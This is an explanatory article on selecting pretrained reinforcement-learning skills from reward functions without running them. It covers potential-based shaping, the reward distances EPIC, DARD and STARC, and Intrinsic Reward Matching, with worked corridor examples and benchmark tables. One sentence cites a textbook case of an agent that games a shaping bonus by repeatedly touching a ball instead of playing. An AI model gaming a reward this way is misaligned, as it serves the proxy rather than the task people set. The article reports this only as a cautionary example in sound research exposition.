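# Choosing policies and inferring tasks from reward functions without environment interaction

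## Rewards, policies and choosing without acting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, learns to collect as much reward as it can. An agent usually trains for one task and has to train again for a new one. Some agents instead learn many behaviours before they are given a task. When they are then given a task as a reward function, they have to choose the right behaviour from those they have learned. They can do this by trying the behaviours out, or by using the reward function to compute which one to choose before taking a step.

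### A robot in a corridor

A robot stands in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. There is a charger in cell 1 and a door in cell 5. The robot's state is the cell it occupies, and its action at each time step is to move left, move right or stay. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A reward function defines the task by assigning a number to each state or step. For example, a reward of 1 in cell 5 and 0 everywhere else defines the task "go to the door and wait there".

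The return of a policy is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards discounted. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward that comes t steps from now is multiplied by 0.9^t.

A skill is one behaviour of a pretrained agent, which the user selects by setting a code that the policy takes as input. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) defines a skill in nearly the same way, as the policy that results from holding the code fixed. This robot has two trained skills, so its code has two values. One sends the robot left to the charger and the other sends it right to the door, and the robot stays where it arrives. On the door task, the right-going skill reaches cell 5 after two steps and collects 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 8.1, while the left-going skill collects 0.

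Regret is the return lost by using the chosen policy instead of the best one. Picking the left-going skill for the door task gives a regret of 8.1. Regret also depends on which policies are included in the comparison. Suppose a new task gives a reward of 1 in cell 4 and nothing elsewhere. The right-going skill passes through cell 4 once and earns 0.9, the left-going skill earns 0, and a policy that stepped right once and stopped would earn 9. Choosing the right-going skill therefore has zero regret relative to the two stored skills, but a regret of 8.1 relative to all possible policies. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines regret as the value of the best candidate minus the value of the recommended one, as does most work on choosing from a fixed list.

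### Picking a skill by trying it

The usual procedure is to run each skill on the new task, add up the reward and keep the skill that scores best. Eysenbach and colleagues note that this is often enough to get a high reward. When the code is a list of continuous numbers, there are too many skills to run them all, so people sample codes instead. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel, 2022) compares its own method with several standard ways of sampling: running ten random codes, sweeping ten codes along a coarse grid, and repeatedly drawing new codes near the best scorers so far. As codes get longer, these samples cover the possible codes more sparsely and are more likely to miss the good skills.

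With enough trial runs, the estimate of a policy's performance converges on the truth, which is why *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) treats selection by full trial runs as the zero-regret reference point for other methods. In the corridor, two runs are enough because nothing is random. On hardware, objects shift and policies themselves often act at random, so more runs are needed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, put the usual budget for robot manipulation at 10 to 60 trials. If two policies truly succeed 50% and 60% of the time and each is run 25 times, the weaker one will come out ahead about one time in five.

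In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) show how many trials it can take to rank policies. They compared four general-purpose robot policies from a crowd-sourced benchmark, using a procedure that keeps the chance of any wrong ranking below 10%. After 1,200 evaluations, two of the six pairs were still undecided. The four policies had mean progress scores of 0.459, 0.403, 0.350 and 0.051, and the undecided pairs were neighbours among the top three. The lowest-scoring policy was easy to tell from the rest. This is somewhat encouraging for skill selection, since the skills in a library tend to differ greatly, but it also means that comparisons need the fewest trials when the answer is already obvious.

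A bad trial can also damage the robot. The skills that Eysenbach and colleagues trained on a simulated two-legged runner include running forwards, running backwards, flipping and falling over, so testing all of them on a real machine would make it fall. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots after practice in simulation, warns that a robot trained without regard for safety can suffer irreversible damage, and it penalises collisions, excessive force and abrupt movements during the practice phase. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) instead puts a filter between the policy and the motors to correct unsafe commands in real time, and tests it on a robot arm and a humanoid. Both measures make a bad trial less dangerous, but the trial still takes time, and neither measure makes it informative about the other skills.

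### Computing instead of running

Suppose that during training we recorded how often the robot visits each cell under each skill when it starts in cell 3, discounting later visits in the same way as rewards. For the right-going skill, the discounted counts are 1 for cell 3, 0.9 for cell 4 and 8.1 for cell 5. For the left-going skill, they are 1 for cell 3, 0.9 for cell 2 and 8.1 for cell 1.

In a new task, the robot is rewarded for reaching the door, but each visit to cell 4, where the floor is wet, carries a penalty of 2. To score a skill, we multiply each cell's reward by the skill's recorded visits to that cell and add the results. The right-going skill scores 8.1 − 1.8 = 6.3 and the left-going skill scores 0, so the robot should go right. If the penalty is 10, the right-going skill scores −0.9, so the robot should go to the charger. We can make this choice without moving the robot. Other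 kinds of stored knowledge can be used instead of visit records. Adeniji and colleagues, for instance, keep the artificial reward that each skill learned to maximise in training and look for the one most like the new task's reward.

Here, "no interaction" means that the agent does not run a policy, on hardware or in a simulator, between learning the new reward and making its choice. The agent may have spent any amount of time in the environment during pretraining; Adeniji and colleagues gave theirs two million steps. It may also score old recordings with the new reward, because the robot made those recordings before the task existed. Further training after the choice is allowed too, so Adeniji and colleagues' selection is free of interaction even though they then fine-tune the selected skill for 100,000 steps.

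Zero-shot reinforcement learning is a stricter version of the idea. As Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) define it in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, an agent first sees transitions from the environment without rewards and builds a compact summary of them. When someone then specifies a reward function, the agent must produce a good policy at once, using only elementary computations and no further learning or planning. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no practice on the new task, or "zero practice shots", as Jeen (2024) puts it in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that plans inside a learned model of the world also avoids interaction, but it fails this definition because it still has to plan after receiving the reward function.

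Researchers have not settled how much computation an agent can do and still count as producing a policy "at once". In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) propose that a method clearly qualifies if the computation needed to produce a policy does not grow with the number of stored behaviours. They acknowledge that the case is less clear when the agent searches through its stored policies.

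Training a policy for every possible reward beforehand would avoid all of this in principle, but Touati and colleagues dismiss it as impractical. A working agent instead represents each task by a task vector, a list of numbers of manageable length that selects the matching policy. There are far more reward functions than such a list can distinguish, so some different rewards must share a vector and get the same policy, as Ollivier (2025) points out in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*. Much of the design of these agents involves deciding which rewards will share a vector.

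### Three forms in which a reward arrives

The most convenient reward is a formula, like "1 in cell 5, 0 elsewhere", because a program can evaluate it any number of times on any state, including states the robot has never visited.

Often the agent has no reward formula, only a set of states from stored data labelled with their rewards. Touati and colleagues also accept this form, but they call it few-shot and reserve "truly zero-shot" for the formula. The agent has to guess the reward everywhere else, and the guess depends on which states are labelled. If the labels for cells 2, 3 and 4 are all 0, they fit a door task and a charger task equally well, whereas one label for cell 5 would be more informative than those three together. Agents can learn to make such guesses from experience with other rewards. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024)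 takes this approach, using a network that turns a small number of labelled states directly into a task vector.

In the remaining case, the reward comes from a learned reward model, a network trained to estimate what people want. Typically, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the network learns to give higher total reward to the clips they prefer. What it learns depends on an assumption about how people judge the clips. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compared the assumption that people add up the reward within each clip with the assumption that they judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They trained reward models on real people's choices in a simulated delivery task. When there were few choices to learn from, the second assumption led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

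A learned reward model can be wrong, so an agent can optimize its reward perfectly and still do something nobody wanted. With a formula or honest labels, the agent's only problem is to optimize the reward well. Zero-shot methods have no built-in safeguard against errors in the learned reward. Ollivier notes that the setting assumes a fully specified reward. He also proves that under the standard objective, the best policy for a task vector is the optimal policy for the average reward that the vector represents, so the policy does not hedge against uncertainty about the reward.

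### Different rewards, same behaviour

To choose by looking at rewards, the agent needs to know when two rewards specify the same task. The raw numbers are a poor guide to this. The returns of the two skills under four versions of the door task are shown below.

| Reward | Right-going skill | Left-going skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in cell 5, 0 elsewhere | 8.1 | 0 |
| The same, times 10 | 81 | 0 |
| The same, plus 1 in every cell | 18.1 | 10 |
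| The same, with shaping | 5.1 | −3 |

Multiplying by a positive number scales every return by the same factor. Adding a constant to every cell raises every return equally, here by 10. The last row shows shaping, which means adding hints to a reward to make learning easier. Careless hints do harm. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the textbook example of a soccer player that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the game.

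In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of hint, called potential-based shaping, that does not change which policies are best. Any function Φ can be used to give each state a number, called its potential, and a step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) lays out a short proof. When the discounted hints along a path are added up, all the potentials cancel except those at the two ends. Discounting shrinks the one at the far end to zero, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can influence.

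In the table, Φ is the cell number. The robot starts in cell 3, so each return falls by exactly 3. The right-going skill now receives rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and so on at successive steps, instead of 0, 0, 1, 1. It is hard to tell from the two sequences that the task is the same.

Shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves the ordering of all policies (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). This holds under any environment dynamics (*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, 2022). The full ordering matters when an agent chooses from a library, because the best possible policy may not be in the library and the agent then has to rank the others correctly.

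When episodes can end, adding a constant to the reward or shaping it can change which skill scores best. If the episode ends at the door and each step until then has a reward of −1, the right-going skill returns −1.9 and the left-going skill, which never finishes, returns −10. Adding 2 to every step changes the returns to 1.9 and 10, so the robot now does better by never leaving. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) warns that preference data do not determine this constant. One remedy it gives is to treat a finished episode as continuing forever with zero reward. Shaping causes a problem because the potential of the last state no longer fades to zero; *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives the formula. If the corridor episode is cut off after three steps, the potentials alone favour the right-going skill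 by 0.729 × (5 − 1), or about 2.9. That outweighs the 0.81 the left-going skill would earn on a task with a reward of 1 at the charger. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends removes this problem.

Rewards can also look alike but favor different behavior. If the reward in cell 1 of the original door task is changed to 1.1 and every other cell stays the same, the left-going skill returns 8.91 against 8.1, so the robot should turn around. A useful measure of distance between rewards therefore has to cancel the harmless differences before comparing the rewards.

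### What can go wrong

Di Ventura and colleagues trace the errors of zero-shot methods to three sources and use these to derive a formal bound on the loss. The agent can misinterpret the reward and produce a task vector for the wrong task. It can interpret the reward correctly but have no stored policy that fits, as with the task that gives reward only in cell 4. Its stored knowledge can also be wrong. When Jeen removed every leftward move from the training data for a maze, a standard zero-shot agent overestimated the value of moves missing from the data and reached neither of its two goals.

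## Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that ignores positive scaling, added constants and potential-based shaping, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). They wanted to check a learned reward model against the true reward without training a policy on it, but the calculation works for any two reward functions. Adeniji and colleagues later used EPIC to match new tasks to skills.

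### The two steps of EPIC

EPIC treats a reward as a number R(s, a, s′) for each transition, meaning a step from state s to state s′ by action a. The first step puts each reward into a standard form, called its canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, S′ and A stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. The formula uses the average reward for leaving s′, the average reward for leaving s and the average reward over all transitions. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the reward for every transition that leaves s. This lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels Φ(s). The potential of s′ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

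The second step takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards:

D(R₁, R₂) = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between the canonical rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is 0 if the rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance.

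The user has to choose the distributions that both formulas sample from. The first formula averages over a distribution of states and a distribution of actions. The second compares the rewards on transitions drawn from a coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad distributions for both formulas. When the averages include many states, an error in the reward of one transition distorts the canonical form less. If a state is missing from both the averages and the comparison, its reward doesn't affect the distance.

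In a smaller example, the corridor has three cells and γ is still 0.9. Reward A is 3 for any step that ends in cell 3 and 0 for any other step. Reward B doubles A and then adds shaping from potentials of 0, 10 and 20 for cells 1, 2 and 3. The averages weight all cells equally.

| Step | A | B | Canonical A | Canonical B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 9 | −1 | −2 |
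| 1 → 3 | 3 | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | −10 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 → 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 → 3 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 → 1 | 0 | −20 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | −11 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 → 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

For the step from cell 1 to cell 3 under B, the average reward for leaving cell 1 is 11, the average for leaving cell 3 is −9 and the overall average is 1. The canonical reward is 24 + 0.9 × (−9) − 11 − 0.9 × 1 = 4. Canonical B is twice canonical A in every row, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. Correlating the raw columns instead would give a distance of 0.38. Under minus A, every canonical value changes sign, so the correlation with A is −1 and the distance is 1.

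### From distance to regret

Suppose the true reward is R₁ and someone uses the best policy for R₂ instead. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

16 K ‖R₁‖₂ D(R₁, R₂) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R₁‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards in R₁. The number K depends on the coverage distribution. At every time step, the probability that either optimal policy makes a given transition must be no more than K times that transition's probability in the coverage distribution. If an optimal policy makes a transition that the sample could never contain, no such K exists and the guarantee is lost. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions; a second version covers continuous ones under a smoothness assumption.

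The bound is very loose. With three cells and three actions, there are 27 possible combinations of state, action and next state. A policy that settles in one cell eventually makes the same transition every time, so K is 27 if the coverage is uniform. For reward A, the factor multiplying the distance is then more than 7,000, while no policy can lose more than 30, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below about 0.004. It does imply that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

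Neither EPIC formula includes the environment's dynamics, so the bound also covers environments with different dynamics, as long as the coverage condition holds there. In one of Gleave and colleagues' gridworlds, two rewards have the same best route if every move succeeds, but different best routes if the agent sometimes slips. Their EPIC distance is 0.27, but training a policy on each reward in the world without slipping would have revealed no difference.

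### Distance and return in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts the results of training. The task was to move a simulated point around a wall to a goal. They learned rewards for it from reward labels, from preferences between clips of behaviour, and with two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations. They then trained new policies on each learned reward and scored them with the true one. They did this in the original maze and in a second maze with the wall moved, where a policy from the first would run straight into it.

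The table gives the distance from the true reward for two coverage distributions, one made of random moves and one that mixes random and expert moves. Returns are averages over nine training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, mixed moves | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
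| From labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| From preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, the two with small EPIC distances from the true reward led to good policies in both mazes, and the two with large distances led to bad ones. This is good evidence that EPIC can tell good rewards from bad ones, but weak evidence that it can make finer distinctions. The preference reward is twice as far from the true reward as the label reward is, yet the policies trained on it did better in the new maze.

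Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to defeat the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random moves rarely reach that spot, so under random coverage Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any learned reward does. Under the expert's moves alone, its distance from the true reward is 0.00005. Only the mixed sample contains enough states near the spot to reveal the difference. Anyone who uses EPIC to choose a behaviour from stored data runs the same risk, because the data may leave out the states where two tasks differ.

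### Steps that cannot happen

The corridor table contains two steps that the robot cannot make, the jumps between cells 1 and 3. EPIC still uses their rewards, because its averages pair every state with every other. This is harmless when the reward is a formula, but a learned reward model has no training data for such steps, so its output there is arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

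Suppose a model matches reward A except on the jump from cell 1 to cell 3, where it outputs 12 instead of 3. No policy can make that jump, so the task is unchanged. Yet the model's EPIC distance from A is 0.40, even if we compare the canonical rewards only on the seven possible steps, because the averages used to compute those rewards include the 12.

Wulfe and colleagues' alternative is the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It keeps the Pearson distance and changes the canonical form to

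C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Now S′ is a state reached by taking a random action from s, and S″ is a state reached the same way from s′. DARD therefore needs a model of the environment's dynamics, which can be learned. The fix is incomplete because S″ in the last term is a successor of s′ and may not be reachable from S′. If we draw the two actions separately for the step from cell 1 to cell 2, S′ can be cell 1 and S″ can be cell 3, which brings back the impossible jump.

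In practice DARD helped a good deal. In a task where an agent dodges bouncing balls, policies trained on a label-based reward model did about as well as policies trained on a shaped version of the true reward. EPIC nonetheless put that model at 0.690 from the truth, while DARD put it at 0.028. On a simulated robot arm, EPIC got the order wrong:

| Reward model | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
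| From labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| From preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

These distances use random moves as coverage. DARD ranks the two models correctly, but a difference of 0.014 in distance goes with a loss of 50 in return, so the distance doesn't show how large the loss is. Wulfe and colleagues also report that DARD works poorly where neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, since small errors in the reward model then dominate. They name robots with short time steps and smooth rewards, such as the negative distance to a goal, as a typical case, which makes this a serious limitation for choosing among robot skills.

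### The case against EPIC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that EPIC bounds the wrong quantity. A loss of 3 is trivial if the available policies' returns range from 0 to 1,000, but total if they range from 0 to 3. They therefore measure regret relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns. They define two properties of a distance, neither of which EPIC has. A distance is "sound" if a small value guarantees small relative regret for any switch from one policy to another that scores at least as well under the substitute reward. It is "complete" if a large value guarantees that some such switch has large relative regret.

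The proof that EPIC is unsound takes two opposite rewards and adds the same large, irrelevant reward to both. In the corridor, A and minus A have a distance of 1. Suppose we add 300 to both for the impossible jump from cell 1 to cell 3. Neither task changes, so the best policy for one is still the worst for the other. But the 300 dominates both canonical rewards, so they are almost perfectly correlated, and the distance over all nine steps falls to 0.017. A larger bonus brings it as close to zero as we like. The general proof does not need impossible steps, because if an action has several possible outcomes, we can raise the reward for some and lower it for others without changing the average, and no policy can exploit that either.

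This is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' bound, which depends on the overall size of the reward. The bonus makes that size almost sixty times larger without changing the available return, so the bound still holds but is too loose to be useful. Skalse and colleagues extend the bound from optimal policies to any pair of policies, which is the version that applies to choosing from a library. How much the flaw matters depends on the form of the reward function. A formula that uses only the cell where the robot arrives has no separate value for an impossible jump, whereas a neural network that takes both states as input can output any value for one.

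To show that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, Skalse and colleagues use two reward functions that are nonzero for only one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the action leads to one outcome and a small positive amount if it leads to another, and the second swaps these amounts. Under either reward, a policy's return depends only on how often it takes that action, so both rewards rank all policies identically in every environment, yet their EPIC distance is above zero. Gleave and colleagues had conceded part of this point, noting that no distance can give a lower bound in arbitrary environments because regret is always zero when actions have no effect.

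### STARC and its cost

Skalse and colleagues' replacement, Standardised Reward Comparison or STARC, is a family of distances that each apply to one particular environment. The main version uses the canonical form

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ now follows the real outcomes of action a in state s. V(s) is the expected return from s, under the reward in question, of some fixed policy such as moving at random. Averaging over real outcomes eliminates the impossible jump and any reshuffling between outcomes. The V terms remove shaping, because shaping with Φ lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s). The next step divides the result by its overall size, and the last measures how far apart the two results are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses half the straight-line distance, which keeps the value between 0 and 1.

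Skalse and colleagues prove that, in finite environments, every STARC distance is sound and complete. Such a distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Any other distance with both guarantees agrees with STARC up to constant factors, so there is little room to improve on STARC in theory.

STARC's practical gain is smaller. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. On the simulated robot arm, where distances range from 0 to 2, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was about 0.9, although the true distance is 0. The estimated distance between the reward and its exact opposite was about 1.7. The estimates put the four tested rewards in the expected order, so they are good enough to pick the nearest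 reward but not to decide whether it is near enough.

STARC also has to compute V for every reward it compares. In a large environment this means training a neural network, even though the policy stays fixed. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object that comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid such computations. The objection is weaker for an agent that has already stored how often a fixed policy visits each state from each starting point, because it can get V for a new reward by multiplying and adding, as the corridor robot did with its visit records.

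### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these distances. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as particularly suitable for offline evaluation when data with true rewards are available. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains its reward model to reduce the EPIC distance. Two recent tests gave less encouraging results.

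Nyanhongo and colleagues examined what happens when data are scarce. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of start and end cells, and EPIC averages over all of these pairs, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 distinct transitions. In a simulation with eight states, they computed a canonical reward that should have been the same whatever the shaping. It was the same when the sample included every transition, but its standard deviation was 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

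Their own distance, SRRD, adds further averages that rely mostly on transitions the data are likely to contain. They compared the distances by how accurately a program using each one identified which agent a reward came from, given examples from each agent. Across 28 combinations of environment and reward type, EPIC was on average only 2.6 percentage points more accurate than a plain correlation with no canonical form, and SRRD was 3.8 points more accurate than EPIC. These figures suggest that EPIC loses much of its advantage when the data are sparse, but they do not show that SRRD would choose better policies, because recognising an agent is a different task from predicting regret.

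*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested EPIC on rewards written by language models. In the systems it compares, a model writes a reward as program code, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. The researchers measured the EPIC distance from each round's best reward to the benchmark's own reward. On ten robot-arm tasks the distances averaged about 0.2 to 0.3, against 0.65 for random rewards, so the language models' rewards clearly reflected the tasks. But within that range the distance did not predict how well the trained policies scored. The rank correlation between the two was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on four locomotion and reaching tasks.

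There are several possible reasons for this. The policies had a limited training budget, so a reward that was easy to learn from could beat one that was closer to the benchmark reward. The robot-arm score counted successes rather than return under the benchmark reward. The sample of transitions came from a competent policy, the same kind of narrow coverage that hid Mirage. An agent choosing among skills it has already trained avoids the first problem, but it still faces the coverage problem and the difficulty of ranking rewards that are all fairly close to the target.

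## Choosing a skill by matching rewards: Intrinsic Reward Matching

EPIC compares two reward functions, so it can help to choose a skill only if the skill has a reward function. Skills that an agent learns without a task have one, because the training procedure creates it. Intrinsic Reward Matching (IRM), the method of Adeniji and colleagues, compares each skill's reward with the new task's reward and selects the skill whose reward is closest.

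### Where a skill's reward comes from

Skill discovery trains two networks together. One is the policy, which takes a code z as input along with the state. The other is the skill discriminator, which estimates from the visited states which code the policy was following. In the 2018 version by Eysenbach and colleagues, the agent draws a code at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. In every state s it receives the reward

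r(s, z) = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the true code and p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. The reward is positive if the state helps to identify the code, zero if the discriminator does no better than chance, and negative if the state points to a different skill. The discriminator trains on the same episodes to improve its estimates. Each skill therefore earns more by going where the others do not. A bonus for random actions pushes the skills further apart, since a skill that moves erratically needs more room to stay recognisable.

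The five-cell corridor has two skills, so p(z) is 0.5. Suppose the trained discriminator gives the right-going skill a probability of 0.01 in cells 1 and 2, 0.5 in cell 3 and 0.99 in cells 4 and 5. That skill's rewards in the five cells are −3.9, −3.9, 0, 0.7 and 0.7, and the left-going skill has the same rewards in reverse order. Researchers call these rewards intrinsic because the agent generates them without an outside task. With the code held fixed, the discriminator is an ordinary reward function, so it is a learned reward model with one reward function per skill.

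Most methods discard the discriminator after pretraining, but Eysenbach and colleagues had already used theirs to choose skills. They took the states from an expert's demonstration and selected the skill most likely to have produced them, according to the discriminator. A simulated runner reproduced demonstrations of standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but not of a handstand. They also noticed that the intrinsic reward for the best skill on each benchmark task was close to the task's reward.

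IRM's experiments use two later methods, in which the code is a list of continuous numbers. *CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trains a discriminator to score matching pairs of codes and transitions higher than mismatched pairs. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, or DADS (Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2019), trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and the code. A skill earns reward when the network predicts the transition better from the skill's own code than from randomly drawn codes. DADS uses this network to plan a sequence of skills for a new task, whereas IRM uses it only to compute rewards.

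### Searching for the closest reward

IRM draws random pairs of states from within rough bounds of the workspace, such as block positions anywhere on a table. It treats each pair as a transition and computes the task's reward and the skill's intrinsic reward for it. It then puts both rewards into EPIC's canonical form, using 1,024 more random samples to estimate the averages in that form, and calculates the distance between them. Neither reward depends on the action, so the search doesn't need actions, and it doesn't run the policy.

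The remaining task is to find the code with the smallest distance. Adeniji and colleagues tried three ways of searching:

- Random search scores 100 random codes and keeps the best.
- The cross-entropy method (CEM) scores 1,000 codes, fits a normal distribution to the best 100 and draws the next 1,000 from it, for five rounds.
- Gradient descent starts from a code in which every number is 0.5 and takes 5,000 small steps in the direction that reduces the distance.

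Adeniji and colleagues also simplify the intrinsic reward by dropping a term that CIC and DADS subtract during training, which compares the current example with others. They argue that this term only adds a constant once the skill is fixed. This is true for CIC, where the term is an average over other transitions. But in DADS the term compares different skill codes on the same transition, so it varies between transitions. Dropping it there would reward a skill for being predictable even when other skills do the same thing.

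The corridor example shows what the matching can and cannot detect. The task and skill rewards depend only on the cell where the robot arrives, so EPIC reduces to the correlation between two lists of five numbers. The table gives the distance from each task's reward to each skill's reward and the return each skill would earn from cell 3.

| Task reward | Distance, right-going | Distance, left-going | Return, right-going | Return, left-going |
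|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in cell 5 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Minus the distance to cell 5 | 0.22 | 0.98 | −2.9 | −37.1 |
| 1 in cell 4 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 in cell 5, −2 in cell 4 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 0 |

IRM chooses correctly in the first three rows. The distance-based reward separates the two skills most clearly because its value is different in every cell. The tasks in the first and third rows have the same distances, since the discriminator gives cells 4 and 5 the same reward. But the right-going skill is the best possible policy for the first task and a poor one for the third.

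For the wet-floor task in the last row, IRM chooses the wrong skill and sends the robot to the charger. The correlation gives cells 4 and 5 equal weight, although the skill that goes right crosses cell 4 once and then stays in cell 5. The visit records from the earlier example give the correct choice because they weight each cell by the time the skill spends there. IRM compares the rewards in each state without accounting for how much that state contributes to the skill's return.

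### Results on simulated robot arms

Adeniji and colleagues tested IRM on a simulated Fetch robot arm, using skills from CIC. In Fetch Reach the arm moves to a target position, and in Fetch Push it pushes a block to a target position. The table gives the reward that each selected skill earned before any training on the task, averaged over three seeds, with standard errors.

| Selection method | Fetch Reach | Fetch Push |
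|---|---|---|
| IRM, CEM | 95.9 ± 1.0 | 80.2 ± 2.5 |
| IRM, random search | 92.5 ± 1.1 | 77.6 ± 2.7 |
| IRM, gradient descent | 87.5 ± 0.2 | 73.1 ± 0.5 |
| Trials of 10 random skills | 85.0 ± 6.2 | 74.3 ± 0.9 |
| CEM using trials | 87.8 ± 1.9 | 75.4 ± 2.6 |
| Trials of 10 skills on a grid | 97.3 ± 0.0 | 72.1 ± 0.0 |
| Old recordings scored with the new reward | 43.9 ± 0.0 | 23.6 ± 0.02 |
| One random skill | 16.7 ± 19 | 51.5 ± 12.5 |

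IRM was far better than a random skill on Reach and clearly better on Push, so the discriminator holds useful information about what the skills do. IRM's scores were closer to those of searches that used trials. Grid search with trials beat IRM on Reach, and the gap between IRM and the best trial-based search on Push was less than twice its standard error. CEM with trials ran about 5,000 episodes and optimised the task reward directly, so there is no obvious reason for reward matching to find better skills. CEM's lower scores may reflect noise or a poor search. IRM's advantage is that it reached similar scores without those episodes.

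The standard errors probably understate the uncertainty. Grid search always tries the same ten codes, and its standard error of zero suggests that all three seeds used the same pretrained agent. If so, the results do not show how much IRM's performance would vary if the skills were trained again.

Scoring old recordings with the new reward also requires no interaction, but it performed poorly. Adeniji and colleagues suggest that this is because it can choose only among skills that the agent had recorded. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the success of ten random trials if the recordings came from the agent's replay memory, which holds 100,000 steps, or 500 Reach episodes. Alternatively, the policy may have kept changing after the recordings, so the same code no longer produced the same behaviour.

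On Franka Kitchen, a benchmark in which an arm manipulates objects in a simulated kitchen, IRM roughly matched the trials:

| Task | IRM, CEM | IRM, gradient descent | 10 random trials | CEM using trials | Random skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move kettle | 105 | 96.2 | 105 | 105 | 18.7 |
| Open slide cabinet | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.81 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Open hinge cabinet | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 7.02 |
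| Flip light switch | 182 | 187 | 190 | 208 | 53.7 |

The selected skills fully solved both cabinet tasks without further training. On the light switch task, choosing a skill by running trials worked better than matching rewards. The skill codes had only two numbers, so ten trials could cover the possible skills fairly well. Adeniji and colleagues describe the switch and cabinet rewards as somewhat sparse, because the arm gets no reward for approaching the right object.

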